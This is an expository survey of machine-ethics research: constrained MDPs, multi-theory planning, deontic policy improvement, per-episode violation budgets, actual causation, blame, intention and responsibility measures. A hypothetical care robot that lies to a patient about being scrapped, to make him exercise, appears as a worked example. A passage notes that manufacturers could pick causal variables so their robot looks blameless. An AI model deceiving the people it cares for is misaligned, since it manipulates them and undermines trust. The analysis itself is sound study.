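Some moral theories need information about other people's interests. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, add a *moral community*, the set of agents whose welfare counts, and give each member its own states and value function. One of their tests adapts John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, the idea that people should choose principles without knowing their own position in society. The designer chooses which facts to hide. For every other agent i, the test then requires

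|V(s) − V_i(s_i)| ≤ τ

whenever the system's state s and the other agent's state s_i are the same apart from the hidden facts. In their example, two lanes of cars merge into one, and one lane has the right of way. If the veil hides the lane, a car should expect roughly the same delay as a car in the same position in the other lane.

The results were disappointing. When the veil hid the lane, no policy passed with a tolerance below 1.69. Above that, the only deterministic policy that passed was never to give way, which is also what the car does without any ethical constraint. Hiding whether the car was moving changed only the threshold, to 1.50, and hiding both facts changed it to 1.78. This is probably because the program works with the values of states instead of occupancies. Its standard constraints require each value to be at least as high as the best unconstrained policy can achieve.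 Giving way lowers the value, so the program cannot represent a policy that does so.

The test takes little computation compared with others that involve a moral community. Nashed and colleagues' bound is 120,000 operations for a problem with 100 states, four other agents with 100 states each, and one hidden fact. The bound for their utilitarian test, which has to predict how every action affects everyone, is about 4.8 billion. In practice, most of the transitions are impossible and the computer can skip them, so a problem of this size took less than a second. But the number of states that the veil constrains grows exponentially with the number of hidden facts, and Nashed and colleagues concede that the constraints are often too restrictive.

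### Several moral theories at once

These designs apply one moral principle at a time. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *Multi-Moral MDP* for cases where the people responsible for a system disagree about ethics or are unsure. It replaces the single reward with several moral theories, which may store different kinds of information. A utilitarian theory might store a number and calculate its expected value, while an absolute ban on stealing stores only whether a policy could lead to theft. The designer ranks the theories, and ties are allowed.

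To choose a policy, Kolker and colleagues use *hypothetical retrospection*, a method from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. One looks back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and asks whether it was defensible given what one knew at the time. If a company tries to develop a life-saving drug and fails, the decision may still have been right. The planner works as follows:

1. It discards every policy that some other policy beats on at least one consideration without doing worse on any.
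2. For each remaining policy, it lists the possible histories and their probabilities.
3. A history raises an objection to its policy under some theory if another policy could have led to a better history and also had better prospects from the start, both according to that theory.
4. The planner drops the objection if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy.
5. It adds up the probabilities of the histories that raise objections, separately for each theory. This total is the policy's *non-acceptability*, and the planner chooses the policy with the lowest.

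Their example is an established dilemma. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying each hour, and so an 84% chance of dying before the delivery. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. With a utility of −10 for each death, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing has one of −5.

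Suppose utilitarianism and the ban on stealing have equal rank. Every history in which Hal steals breaks the ban, so stealing has a non-acceptability of 1. Waiting raises a utilitarian objection only if Hal dies, so its non-acceptability is 0.84, and the planner selects waiting. The result would be the same if each death had a utility of −1,000,000, because objections depend only on which history and which prospects are better, not on how much better they are. The utilitarian objections to waiting can never add up to more than 1, so waiting can at worst tie with stealing. Equal rank therefore does not balance the theories in the ordinary sense. If the designer ranks utilitarianism higher, the objections to stealing disappear and Hal steals.

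In a larger version, Hal has to get to Carla's house and search it, may be arrested on the way, and can leave money. Kolker and colleagues treat Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare as separate theories. If the two rank equally, Hal steals, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. If Carla's welfare ranks higher, he stays at home. Adding the ban on stealing at equal rank raises the non-acceptability to 0.237, but Hal still steals.

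The ban was decisive in the smaller model but adds only 0.128 here, which matches the probability that Hal survives two ten-minute steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). In most histories he never gets as far as stealing, so he does not break the ban. A supposedly absolute prohibition therefore has little weight against a plan to steal that will probably fail.

Svegliato and colleagues follow the usual order, setting a moral limit and then maximizing task value. Kolker and colleagues' Multi-Moral MDP can reverse this by setting a limit on task costs and then selecting the least objectionable policy within it. Without such a limit, an ethical investment system might donate to charity until the company went bankrupt. The method suits only small problems, because a policy can have exponentially many histories and the planner has to compare them all.

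### Improving a policy under an obligation

A constraint can also be a logical formula. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. One of its formulas requires a robot to have at least a 0.85 probability of avoiding a hazard until it reaches its goal. Such formulas describe the order of events, which matters for many ordinary norms. For example, a care robot might finish sooner by making breakfast first, but the person it looks after expects to shower before breakfast on most days.

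Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and goes through the states one at a time. For each action available in a state, it calculates the probability of satisfying the formula if the agent takes that action now and follows the current policy afterwards. It discards actions for which this probability is below the threshold. If the most valuable remaining action improves the policy, the algorithm switches to it. It stops after a full pass through the states without any changes.

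Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm's result is a *local optimum*, which means that no change in a single state would improve the policy without breaking the rule. A much better policy may still exist. In one test, a robot on a six-state grid had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.3. The algorithm found a policy that did so with a value of 26.03, but the best such policy had a value of 78.71. The best policy goes south in state 1 and west in state 4. The initial policy also went south in state 1, but it went east in state 4. Going east in state 4 made going south in state 1 look bad, so the algorithm changed state 1 to east and never changed it back.

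Occasional random choices can help the algorithm escape. On the same grid with the hazard rule, the algorithm did best when set to choose randomly 40% of the time, finding the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

The algorithm's test for discarding actions also has a gap, because the rule applies to the probability of success from the start of the task, but the algorithm applies the threshold to the probability from each state. Suppose the robot's first move leads to a corridor 90% of the time and to the hazard 10% of the time. A slow route from the corridor always reaches the goal, so the robot succeeds 90% of the time overall. A faster route from the corridor succeeds 86% of the time, which is above the 85% threshold, so the algorithm accepts it. The overall probability then falls to 0.9 × 0.86, or about 77%, which breaks the rule. The proof overlooks this case. The algorithm could avoid the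 problem by recalculating the probability from the start before accepting any change.

### When no policy passes

A designer can set a moral test that no policy passes. Suppose the robot on the ward has a duty not to disturb the patient, with a penalty of 1, and a duty to give the medicine, with a penalty of 2. Over ten discounted visits, always waking the patient gives a total penalty of 10, and never waking the patient gives a total of 20. If the tolerance is 8, no policy is acceptable.

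Svegliato and colleagues advise developers in this situation to reconsider the moral implications of the system, and to change the model or the ethical context only if that is safe. Nashed and colleagues see the method's ability to fail as an advantage. One of their tests, based on the Golden Rule, forbids actions that reduce another agent's expected value by more than a tolerance. In a version of the merging problem with an added risk of accidents, no policy passed with a tolerance below 0.5. Designers would learn from this that the car would put someone at too much risk whatever it did, and they could decide not to build it.

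This answer works well during development but less well once the robot is working on the ward. If the robot refuses to act, the patient sleeps through every dose, which has the higher penalty. Kolker and colleagues present it as an advantage that their planner returns the least objectionable policy even when every policy is open to objection. The two approaches are compatible, because a hospital could refuse to deploy any robot that has no acceptable policy and still program the robots it does deploy to choose the smallest penalty if an unforeseen conflict arises.

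### Averages that hide serious violations

A limit on expected cost applies to an average, so harmless nights can offset a night with an injury. Suppose a hospital assigns a cost of 1 to a disturbance and 100 to an injury, and limits the expected cost to 1 per night. Robot A disturbs one patient every night. Robot B injures one patient every 100 nights and disturbs nobody on the other 99. Both meet the limit with an expected cost of 1, so if Robot B delivers slightly more medicine, it scores higher in the constrained MDP.

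The hospital can solve this problem with a separate limit on injuries, such as one per thousand nights. A separate limit does not help if the violations are all of the same kind. Robot C disturbs nobody on 99 nights and then wakes the same patient 100 times in one night, so it has the same average number of disturbances as Robot A.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, looked for this effect in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights monsters. In one dilemma, killing a harmless animal was a violation. An agent without any ethics killed at least one in 95% of its games. The researchers then compared three ways of reducing the killing:

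- a fixed penalty for each violation;
- a limit on the average number of violations, which a penalty enforces by rising whenever the average is too high;
- a budget of one violation per game, with almost no credit for the score in any game that exceeds it.

Among agents with similar average scores, between 34.2 and 35.3, the agent with a budget for each game killed more than one animal in 0.4% of its games, compared with 1.3% for the agent with a limit on the average and 13.8% for the agent with a fixed penalty. The average limit worked nearly as well as the budget here, but much worse in a dilemma about cutting too much wood, where the agent with an average limit had more than one violation in 55% of its games and the agent with a budget in 10%. How much harm the averaging does therefore depends on the task. These results come from one game and three training runs per setting, and one of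 the runs on the wood dilemma failed.

The method with a budget for each game is closer to the reward-based approach than to a separate constraint. Singh and colleagues calculate a utility from each game's score and number of violations, then average the utilities over games. During a game, the agent observes the running totals and receives each change in utility as its reward, so the method combines state augmentation with a different reward. Giving the same running totals to an agent with an ordinary weighted reward did not produce the same improvement, so the improvement came from the new objective.

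Other remedies are closer to a constraint. A designer can limit the average over the worst cases, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. On the worst 1% of nights, Robot A causes one disturbance and Robot C causes 100, so Robot A meets a limit of 5 and Robot C does not. A *chance constraint* instead limits the probability of a bad night, for example by allowing more than one disturbance on at most one night in a thousand. The designer can also add the number of disturbances still allowed to the state and remove the option of waking the patient when none are left.

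*Shielding* blocks unsafe actions, whatever policy the agent has learned. Singh and colleagues object that this puts the safety in the shield rather than in the agent, but anyone who wants to keep ethics separate from the task has already accepted something similar. They also point out that limiting an average is sometimes appropriate. If a robot uses too much electricity one night, it can make up for it by using less the next, but a patient whom it woke 100 times doesn't benefit from other patients' quiet nights.

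## Giving the agent a model of causation, blame and intention

A limit on injuries covers every injury on the ward, including those the robot didn't cause, such as when a visitor knocks a patient over. A hospital that wants to hold the robot responsible only for the injuries it caused has to work out which ones those are. Some researchers therefore make causation an explicit part of the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) report in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that there is general agreement that a definition of moral responsibility has to combine causation, blameworthiness and intention. All three now have mathematical definitions, although these sometimes conflict.

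### Structural causal models and actual causes

A *structural causal model* describes a situation with variables and equations. Some variables stand for background factors that the model does not explain, and each of the others has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. For example, an equation might set "patient awake" to true if the robot spoke, a nurse came in or the patient had a bad dream. To answer a "what if" question, one makes an *intervention*, replacing a variable's equation with a chosen value, and then solves the remaining equations. If the robot spoke last night and neither of the other two things happened, an intervention that silences the robot leaves the patient asleep. An MDP has no such equations, and several causal models can fit the same transition probabilities, so the designer has to supply the equations.

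Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes general causal claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims about particular events, such as that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year. Blame usually depends on the second kind, called *actual causation*. Under the standard legal test, an event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the example above, the robot's speaking is a but-for cause of the patient's waking.

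The test fails when there is a backup cause. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Without her throw Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw is not a but-for cause, although it is obviously what broke the bottle. Halpern's model of the case has five variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

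- ST and BT: whether Suzy throws and whether Billy throws.
- SH: whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle. It does if she throws.
- BH: whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. It does if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- BS: whether the bottle shatters. It does if either rock hits.

Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Under Halpern's modified definition of 2015, an event, or a combination of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

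1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds them at their actual values and changes the event, the outcome no longer happens.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Suzy's throw meets the first condition because she threw and the bottle shattered. For the second, one holds BH at its actual value of 0, since Billy's rock did not hit anything, and changes ST to 0. Neither rock then hits, and the bottle stays whole. The third condition rules out causes with irrelevant additions, such as "Suzy threw and sneezed", and her throw alone meets it because it has no smaller part. Billy's throw fails the second condition because Suzy's rock still hits the bottle without it, whichever other variables one holds fixed. When the set of fixed variables is empty, the second condition is the but-for test,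 so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

The two earlier versions also let one give other variables values they did not actually have, for example by supposing that Billy never threw. They therefore need an extra condition to rule out false causes, and the 2001 condition was too weak. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not fire, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unused gun was a cause of the death, because one could suppose that the second man had fired and the third had not. The 2005 version corrected this.

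### A learner that avoids causing harm

Herlau used the theory of actual causation to train a reinforcement learning agent. In his example, Albert can camp in a dry forest. A safe campsite earns him 10 points. An unsafe one is easier to reach and earns 20, but his campfire there will burn down the forest, which carries a penalty of 100. A pyromaniac will also burn down the forest whatever Albert does. Albert's total is −100 if he does not camp, −90 if he camps safely and −80 if he camps unsafely. An agent that maximizes this reward burns down the forest, because the penalty for the fire applies in every case.

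Herlau's principle is that agents are to blame for the outcomes of events they cause, and not for the outcomes of other events. His method finds every actual cause of the fire and calculates how far the agent is to blame for each one. The penalty is then 100 multiplied by the largest of these degrees of blame. In simplified form, the degree of blame is

B = 1 − (expected time until the cause occurs) / (longest expected time the agent could have achieved)

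If the agent could have put off an unsafe campfire for 20 steps but lights one after a single step, B is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. If nothing the agent does affects when the pyromaniac acts, the two times are equal and B is 0. Herlau measures time because probabilities can be misleading. If the agent burns down the forest before the pyromaniac does, for example, it appears from the probabilities to have prevented the pyromaniac from doing so.

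The longest achievable time also carries over from earlier steps. An agent that does something catastrophic remains to blame even if it behaves perfectly while the effects unfold. If it gets back to a safe state before any harm occurs, it is no longer to blame. Herlau compares this to a habitually reckless driver, who should not be blamed for an accident on a day when he drives safely.

The designer supplies the causal model and specifies how the states of the MDP determine its variables. The agent learns from experience how its actions affect the timing of each cause, and it learns a policy by Q-learning with the altered reward. In the experiment, the pyromaniac had a 10% chance of starting a fire at each step. Herlau trained 50 agents of each type and tested each one on 100 episodes, scoring them with the original reward:

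| | Causal agent | Ordinary Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions always work | −90.0 | −80.0 |
| Agent's actions work 70% of the time | −90.6 | −82.3 |

The causal agent learned to camp safely, while the ordinary agent learned to burn down the forest. When actions always worked, the causal agent's estimated blame was 0.989 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. Ignoring discounting, this made its altered reward about 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 for camping unsafely and 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 for camping safely.

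A designer could have produced the same behaviour with a penalty of 100 for lighting an unsafe fire. Herlau accepts that changing the reward can solve the problem and argues only that the change should follow from a causal analysis. The method's advantage over a fixed penalty is that the agent discovers for itself which causes it can influence. The same formula would also assign partial blame to an agent that could have delayed the pyromaniac and did not, although the experiment did not include this case.

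The choice of definition of actual cause matters in the camping story, although Herlau, who uses the 2001 definition, says the practical differences are minute. If Albert and the pyromaniac both start fires, and either fire would be enough to burn the forest, the 2001 definition counts each fire as a cause, while the modified definition counts only the two fires together. This disagreement doesn't arise in the experiment because an episode ends when the forest burns. If Albert burns it down first, the pyromaniac never acts, so Albert's campfire is an ordinary but-for cause.

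### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame depends on how much the agent could have reduced the probability of the bad outcome, and on what that would have cost. For an action a and an alternative a′, let

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

The degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is then

δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

where c is the expected cost of an action and N is a number greater than any of the costs. The modeller chooses N, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The overall degree of blameworthiness of a is the highest value that any alternative produces.

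An alternative's cost matters because it can be too much to expect of someone. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom was otherwise certain to die, so δ is 1, but people do not usually blame someone in Bob's position. If N is only slightly larger than the cost of Bob's life, his degree of blameworthiness is close to 0.

Suppose the ward robot sees a frail patient getting out of bed. It has three options:

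| Action | Chance that the patient falls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is | 50% | 0 |
| Call a nurse | 20% | 1 |
| Go and support the patient | 10% | 6 |

If N is 10, staying put has a blameworthiness of 0.3 × 9/10 = 0.27 relative to calling a nurse and 0.4 × 4/10 = 0.16 relative to supporting the patient. Its overall degree is the larger figure, 0.27. Only supporting the patient has a lower risk than calling a nurse, so calling a nurse has a degree of 0.1 × 5/10 = 0.05. If N is 100, cost hardly matters, and the degrees rise to 0.376 for staying put and 0.095 for calling a nurse. A robot that supports the patient has a degree of 0 even if the patient falls, because no alternative had a lower risk.

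The measure applies to one outcome at a time. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing, and pulling a lever would give one of them an 80% chance of survival but would not help the other five. If pulling the lever has no downside, an agent that does not pull it has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 for that person's death and 0 for each of the other five.

The probabilities do not have to be the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely believe an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may not know a drug's side effects because he was too lazy to read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor should have had. Someone therefore has to decide what a robot ought to have known.

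The result is more controversial when a backup is certain to succeed. In a case based on one by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. Jones caused the death and intended it. But if Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died anyway, so δ and Jones's blameworthiness are both 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and add that nobody could really be certain of such a backup.

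The same formula gives Albert a degree of 0 for burning down a forest that the pyromaniac was certain to burn eventually, whereas Herlau's gives him nearly 1. The two results are closer if one describes the harm more precisely, as the forest burning within five steps. The pyromaniac has only a 41% chance of causing that, so an unsafe campfire that is certain to cause it has a δ of 0.59. Albert's blame then depends on how someone describes the harm.

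### Intention and foreseen side effects

Intention matters to moral judgement because people often treat a harm that someone aimed at differently from a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner roughly define an agent as intending an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, which makes it possible to calculate what it would have done. Someone who diverts a trolley to save five people does not intend the death of the person on the side track, because they would have diverted it even if that person had survived.

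Their definition requires the agent's utility function, which may be unknown for a policy that a machine has learned. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, instead look for evidence of intention in the policy itself. Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, develops the method further. It compares three probabilities of reaching a given set of states, such as those in which a car hits a pedestrian: the highest that any policy could achieve (P_max), the lowest (P_min), and that of the agent's own policy (P_π). From these it calculates

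agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

If the best policy for causing a collision succeeds 80% of the time, the best policy for avoiding one still collides 20% of the time, and the agent collides 65% of the time, then agency is 0.6 and the intention quotient is 0.75. A high quotient means little when agency is low, because the agent could hardly have affected the result, so the method weights each quotient in a sequence of states by the agency in that state. If the next state has an agency of 0.1 and a quotient of 0, the combined quotient is 0.64, compared with a simple average of 0.375.

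Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states. To keep the comparison realistic, the researchers excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. When average agency was at least 0.5, they counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. The thesis describes these thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary, and suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, which is higher in a criminal trial than in a civil one.

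Analysis of the accident alone was inconclusive. The quotient was 0.73, but agency was only 0.18, because even a careful driver might have hit the pedestrian in those conditions. The researchers then repeated the analysis, keeping the movements of the car and pedestrian the same but varying the road conditions, the presence of the truck, and how cautious the pedestrian was. After 20 variations, the average quotient was 0.84 and average agency reached 0.50, which counts as evidence of intention. The whole analysis took about five minutes.

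They also compared this driver with two others. The number of situations in the table includes the original accident.

| Driver | Situations analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if the opportunity arises | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

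These results match how the researchers designed the drivers. They do not show that people would judge the drivers the same way, and the thesis notes that showing this would require an experiment with human subjects.

The method also has no access to the agent's beliefs. In the thesis's example, a car misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. It consistently speeds in slow zones, so the method may find evidence that it intends to speed, although it is trying to obey the signs. The thesis defends this result on the grounds that the danger to other road users is the same.

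Side effects are a harder problem because the intention quotient can't distinguish a harm the agent aims at from one it merely accepts. Suppose the ward robot always wakes the patient because that is the only way to deliver a dose. No policy disturbs the patient more reliably, so the robot's intention quotient for doing so is 1. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, however, the robot does not intend the disturbance, because it would have delivered the dose just as readily if the patient had slept through it.

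The calculation needs only an MDP, the agent's policy and a set of policies for comparison, so a defender of the standard model can fairly reply that some evidence about intention does not require a structural causal model. But a high quotient does not show that the driver caused a particular collision, because a pedestrian could have run into the car.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

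Many harms depend on what several agents do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a group of fishermen who all overfish, so that the stocks collapse. If each fisherman has good reason to believe that the others will overfish, his own restraint would probably change nothing, so his degree of blameworthiness is low. But together they could have prevented the collapse, so the group, treated as a single agent, has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1.

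Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest dividing this among the members by building on a measure that Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other changes needed before that agent's choice alone would decide the outcome. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch first, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

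Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend this kind of analysis to agents that act over time. In a decentralized partially observable MDP, several agents affect the same process, and each observes only part of it. The researchers connect this model to structural causal models so that they can apply existing definitions of actual cause. They argue that an agent's responsibility should depend on how many actual causes it takes part in and on whether it can manipulate its own degree of responsibility.

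The second point matters because a simple use of 1/(1 + k) can reward an agent for making more mistakes. Suppose a robot leaves a bed rail down and the patient falls. If that mistake was the only cause, k is 0 and its degree of responsibility is 1. If the robot also left the floor wet, and either mistake would have been enough, the rail would have made a difference only if the robot had avoided the other mistake, so k is 1 and the degree drops to 1/2. In simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues, the choice of definition affected how much responsibility each agent received.

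Calculating responsibility exactly soon becomes infeasible. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) therefore approximate it with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a sample of the possibilities and concentrates on the most promising. They use the search to find actual causes, then calculate each agent's responsibility from them. If the search misses a cause, an agent's share may be wrong. *Towards Responsible AI* leaves aside such group questions, including cases where a group should answer for an outcome that none of its members intended.

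### Causal models for ethical rules

Other researchers use causal models to apply explicit moral principles, as in HERA, a software library for hybrid ethical reasoning agents. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe each situation with a *causal agency model*, a structural causal model with yes-or-no variables. The designer adds the utility of each action and consequence and lists what the agent intends by each action. A robot can then judge the same action by several principles and ask a person for advice if the results conflict.

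One of HERA's principles is the *principle of double effect*, which accepts some harms as side effects but never as means. In HERA, an action is permissible under this principle if it is not bad in itself, the agent intends something good and nothing bad, no bad consequence is a means to a good one, and the good consequences outweigh the bad.

In Lindner and colleagues' example, a care robot wants Mr. Smith to exercise, so it falsely tells him that it will end up in a junkyard if he does not. The lie gives him a false belief (utility −1), which motivates him to exercise, and the exercise makes him healthy (utility 5). The utilitarian principle permits the lie because lying produces the highest total utility. The principle of double effect forbids it because the false belief is a means to his health. The verdicts differ because double effect depends on the causal chain as well as the total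 utility.

HERA's reliance on but-for causes creates a problem in another of its examples. An overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the heaviest person overboard. That person dies either way, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, and HERA does not count the death as a direct consequence of the action. Halpern's modified definition does count the action as a cause, because if the boat's staying afloat is held fixed, he survives unless the crew throws him overboard. The principle of double effect permits the action under either definition, because HERA gives his death a utility of −1 and the survival of the other three a utility of 3. But a robot that used HERA to explain its decision would not mention that it had killed someone.

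*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) gives an account of causation designed for cases with more than one sufficient cause. It uses an action language, a formal notation for how events change the state of the world, and bases its definition of cause on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. An event passes the test if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

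In one example, a speaker factory and a factory that makes life-saving medicine discharge wastewater into a lake that supplies a village. Either factory's discharge is enough to leave the village without drinkable water. If the speaker factory starts production a few hours earlier, it alone is a cause of the harm, but if both start at the same time, both are causes. Identifying the causes is only the first step in an ethical assessment, which might also consider that patients depend on the medicine or that one factory had permission to discharge its waste.

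Sarmiento and colleagues translated their definition into a logic program and proved that the program finds exactly the causes that the definition implies. But their account assumes that the result of every event is certain, so it doesn't directly apply to an MDP, where actions have uncertain effects.

### Disagreements over variables and definitions

Whether an event counts as a cause depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model of Suzy and Billy records only who throws and whether the bottle shatters, their throws are interchangeable, and neither alone is a cause under the modified definition. Adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle distinguishes the two throws.

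A railway example is more troubling, because whether an action counts as a cause depends on how the model's variables are chosen. An engineer flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If a single variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. But if the model has one variable for whether the train took the left track and another for whether it took the right, one can undo the flip while holding fixed that the train did not take the left track. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so flipping the switch counts as a cause.

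Intention also depends on which variables the model includes. In a variant of the trolley case, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side track. If the model has separate variables for being hit and dying, an agent that diverts the trolley intends to hit the person but not to kill them. If one variable covers both, the agent intends the death.

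Halpern argues that this flexibility is often a strength, because the variables reflect what the modeller cares about. If it matters how a forest fire started, for example, the model should include the mechanism. This is reasonable for understanding an event but less so for assigning blame, because a manufacturer that builds the causal model for its own robot could choose variables that make the robot look innocent. Preventing this would require fixing the variables before an accident or letting an independent party choose them.

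The definitions also disagree even when everyone accepts the same facts. Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The causes depend on how much pollutant is enough to kill them:

| Amount that kills the fish | 2001 and 2005 definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B are each a cause | A and B are each a cause |
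| 80 kg | A is a cause, and B may be | Only A is a cause |
| 50 kg | A and B are each a cause | Only A and B together are a cause |

In the middle row, the earlier definitions make B a cause only if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. It is odd for B's causal role to depend on something A could have done but didn't. The modified definition does not make B a cause, but Halpern notes that the law typically treats B as a contributing cause here. He suggests using degrees of responsibility and blame for such cases, rather than causation alone.

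All three versions sometimes give a strange answer. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If one holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already combined the theory with assumptions about what normally happens, to repair what he called a serious defect in the definition. Here, one would ignore the scenario with poison and no antidote because it contradicts the assassin's plan. This gives a more sensible answer, but someone now has to decide what is normal as well as which variables to include.

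Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one. But he proves that all three versions accept every but-for cause, so they differ only about events that fail that test. The disagreement matters more if such events are common, as Sarmiento and colleagues argue. Their examples include pollution and economic losses.

### The cost of checking causes

Even with an agreed definition, checking for actual causes can take too long. To test a single event under the modified definition, a computer may have to consider every set of other variables it could hold fixed. With thirty other variables, there are about a billion such sets. Halpern proves that the problem is *NP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The problem is even harder under the earlier definitions.

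A process that runs over time makes this worse, because each step needs its own variables. With five variables per step, a model of 100 steps has 500. Other parts of a moral assessment take less computation. The time to calculate a degree of blameworthiness grows only polynomially with the number of situations the agent considers possible. In the car experiment, a computer could usually calculate the probabilities for the intention quotient in less than a second.

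Designers can keep the search for causes manageable by using a small causal model alongside a larger MDP. Herlau's camping model has only four variables besides the background factors, however many steps an episode takes. But a smaller model leaves out more of what happened, and the railway example shows that even splitting one variable in two can change who counts as the cause of an outcome.

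## Ethics as more than a moral code

HERA's principles are rules that a designer gives to a robot, and so are the rewards, limits and measures of blame in the other designs. Some philosophers hold that even a perfect set of rules would cover only part of ethics, leaving out what makes a life good, what a good character is like, and how to decide when the rules conflict or don't fit the situation.

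The words "ethics" and "morality" do not mark this difference by themselves. "Ethics" comes from Greek and "morality" from Latin, but both go back to words for custom or disposition. The doctoral thesis *Ethique et poétique dans l'œuvre de Paul Ricœur* (2012) notes that writers often use the two words in the same sense.

### Law without a lawgiver

Elizabeth Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, argues that people should give up the ideas of moral obligation, moral duty and the moral "ought", if they are psychologically able to. She accepts the ordinary "ought", as when we say that a machine ought to have oil because it runs badly without it. The moral "ought" adds something like a verdict of guilty or not guilty, and she thinks this sense came from law. Jews, Stoics and Christians believed that God required whatever virtue requires, so they could speak literally of a law that bound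 them. Later philosophers stopped believing in the lawgiver but kept the vocabulary. Anscombe compares them to people who still use the word "criminal" after abolishing and forgetting their criminal law and courts.

She considers several replacements for the lawgiver and finds none convincing. The norms of a society can be terrible. She finds Kant's idea that people legislate for themselves absurd, because a legislator needs superior power. A contract binds only people who know they are making one. One could look for norms in the human virtues, much as a full set of teeth is the norm for the species, but such a norm is no longer a law.

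Anscombe's alternative is to describe acts more exactly, by asking whether an act is unjust or untruthful rather than whether it is morally wrong. In some cases the answer is immediate. Having a man punished for a crime he clearly did not commit is unjust, and no good consequences can change that, so Anscombe keeps absolute prohibitions while rejecting the moral "ought". Other cases depend on the circumstances. Depriving someone of his property is normally unjust, but perhaps not if blowing up his machine would divert a flood. One can decide such cases only by what is reasonable, and she holds that nobody could state a general rule for this, only give examples.

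Anscombe's argument matters for MDPs even if her history is wrong, because a designer who chooses the states and actions also chooses the descriptions under which an act can count as good or bad. Anscombe objects that Kant's test for moral rules is useless without some account of which descriptions are relevant, since the same act may be "a lie" or "a lie in such-and-such circumstances". She adds that one can always imagine a further circumstance that would change how a description applies. If she is right, state augmentation can improve a robot's description of its situation but cannot make it complete.

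### Morality as one system within ethics

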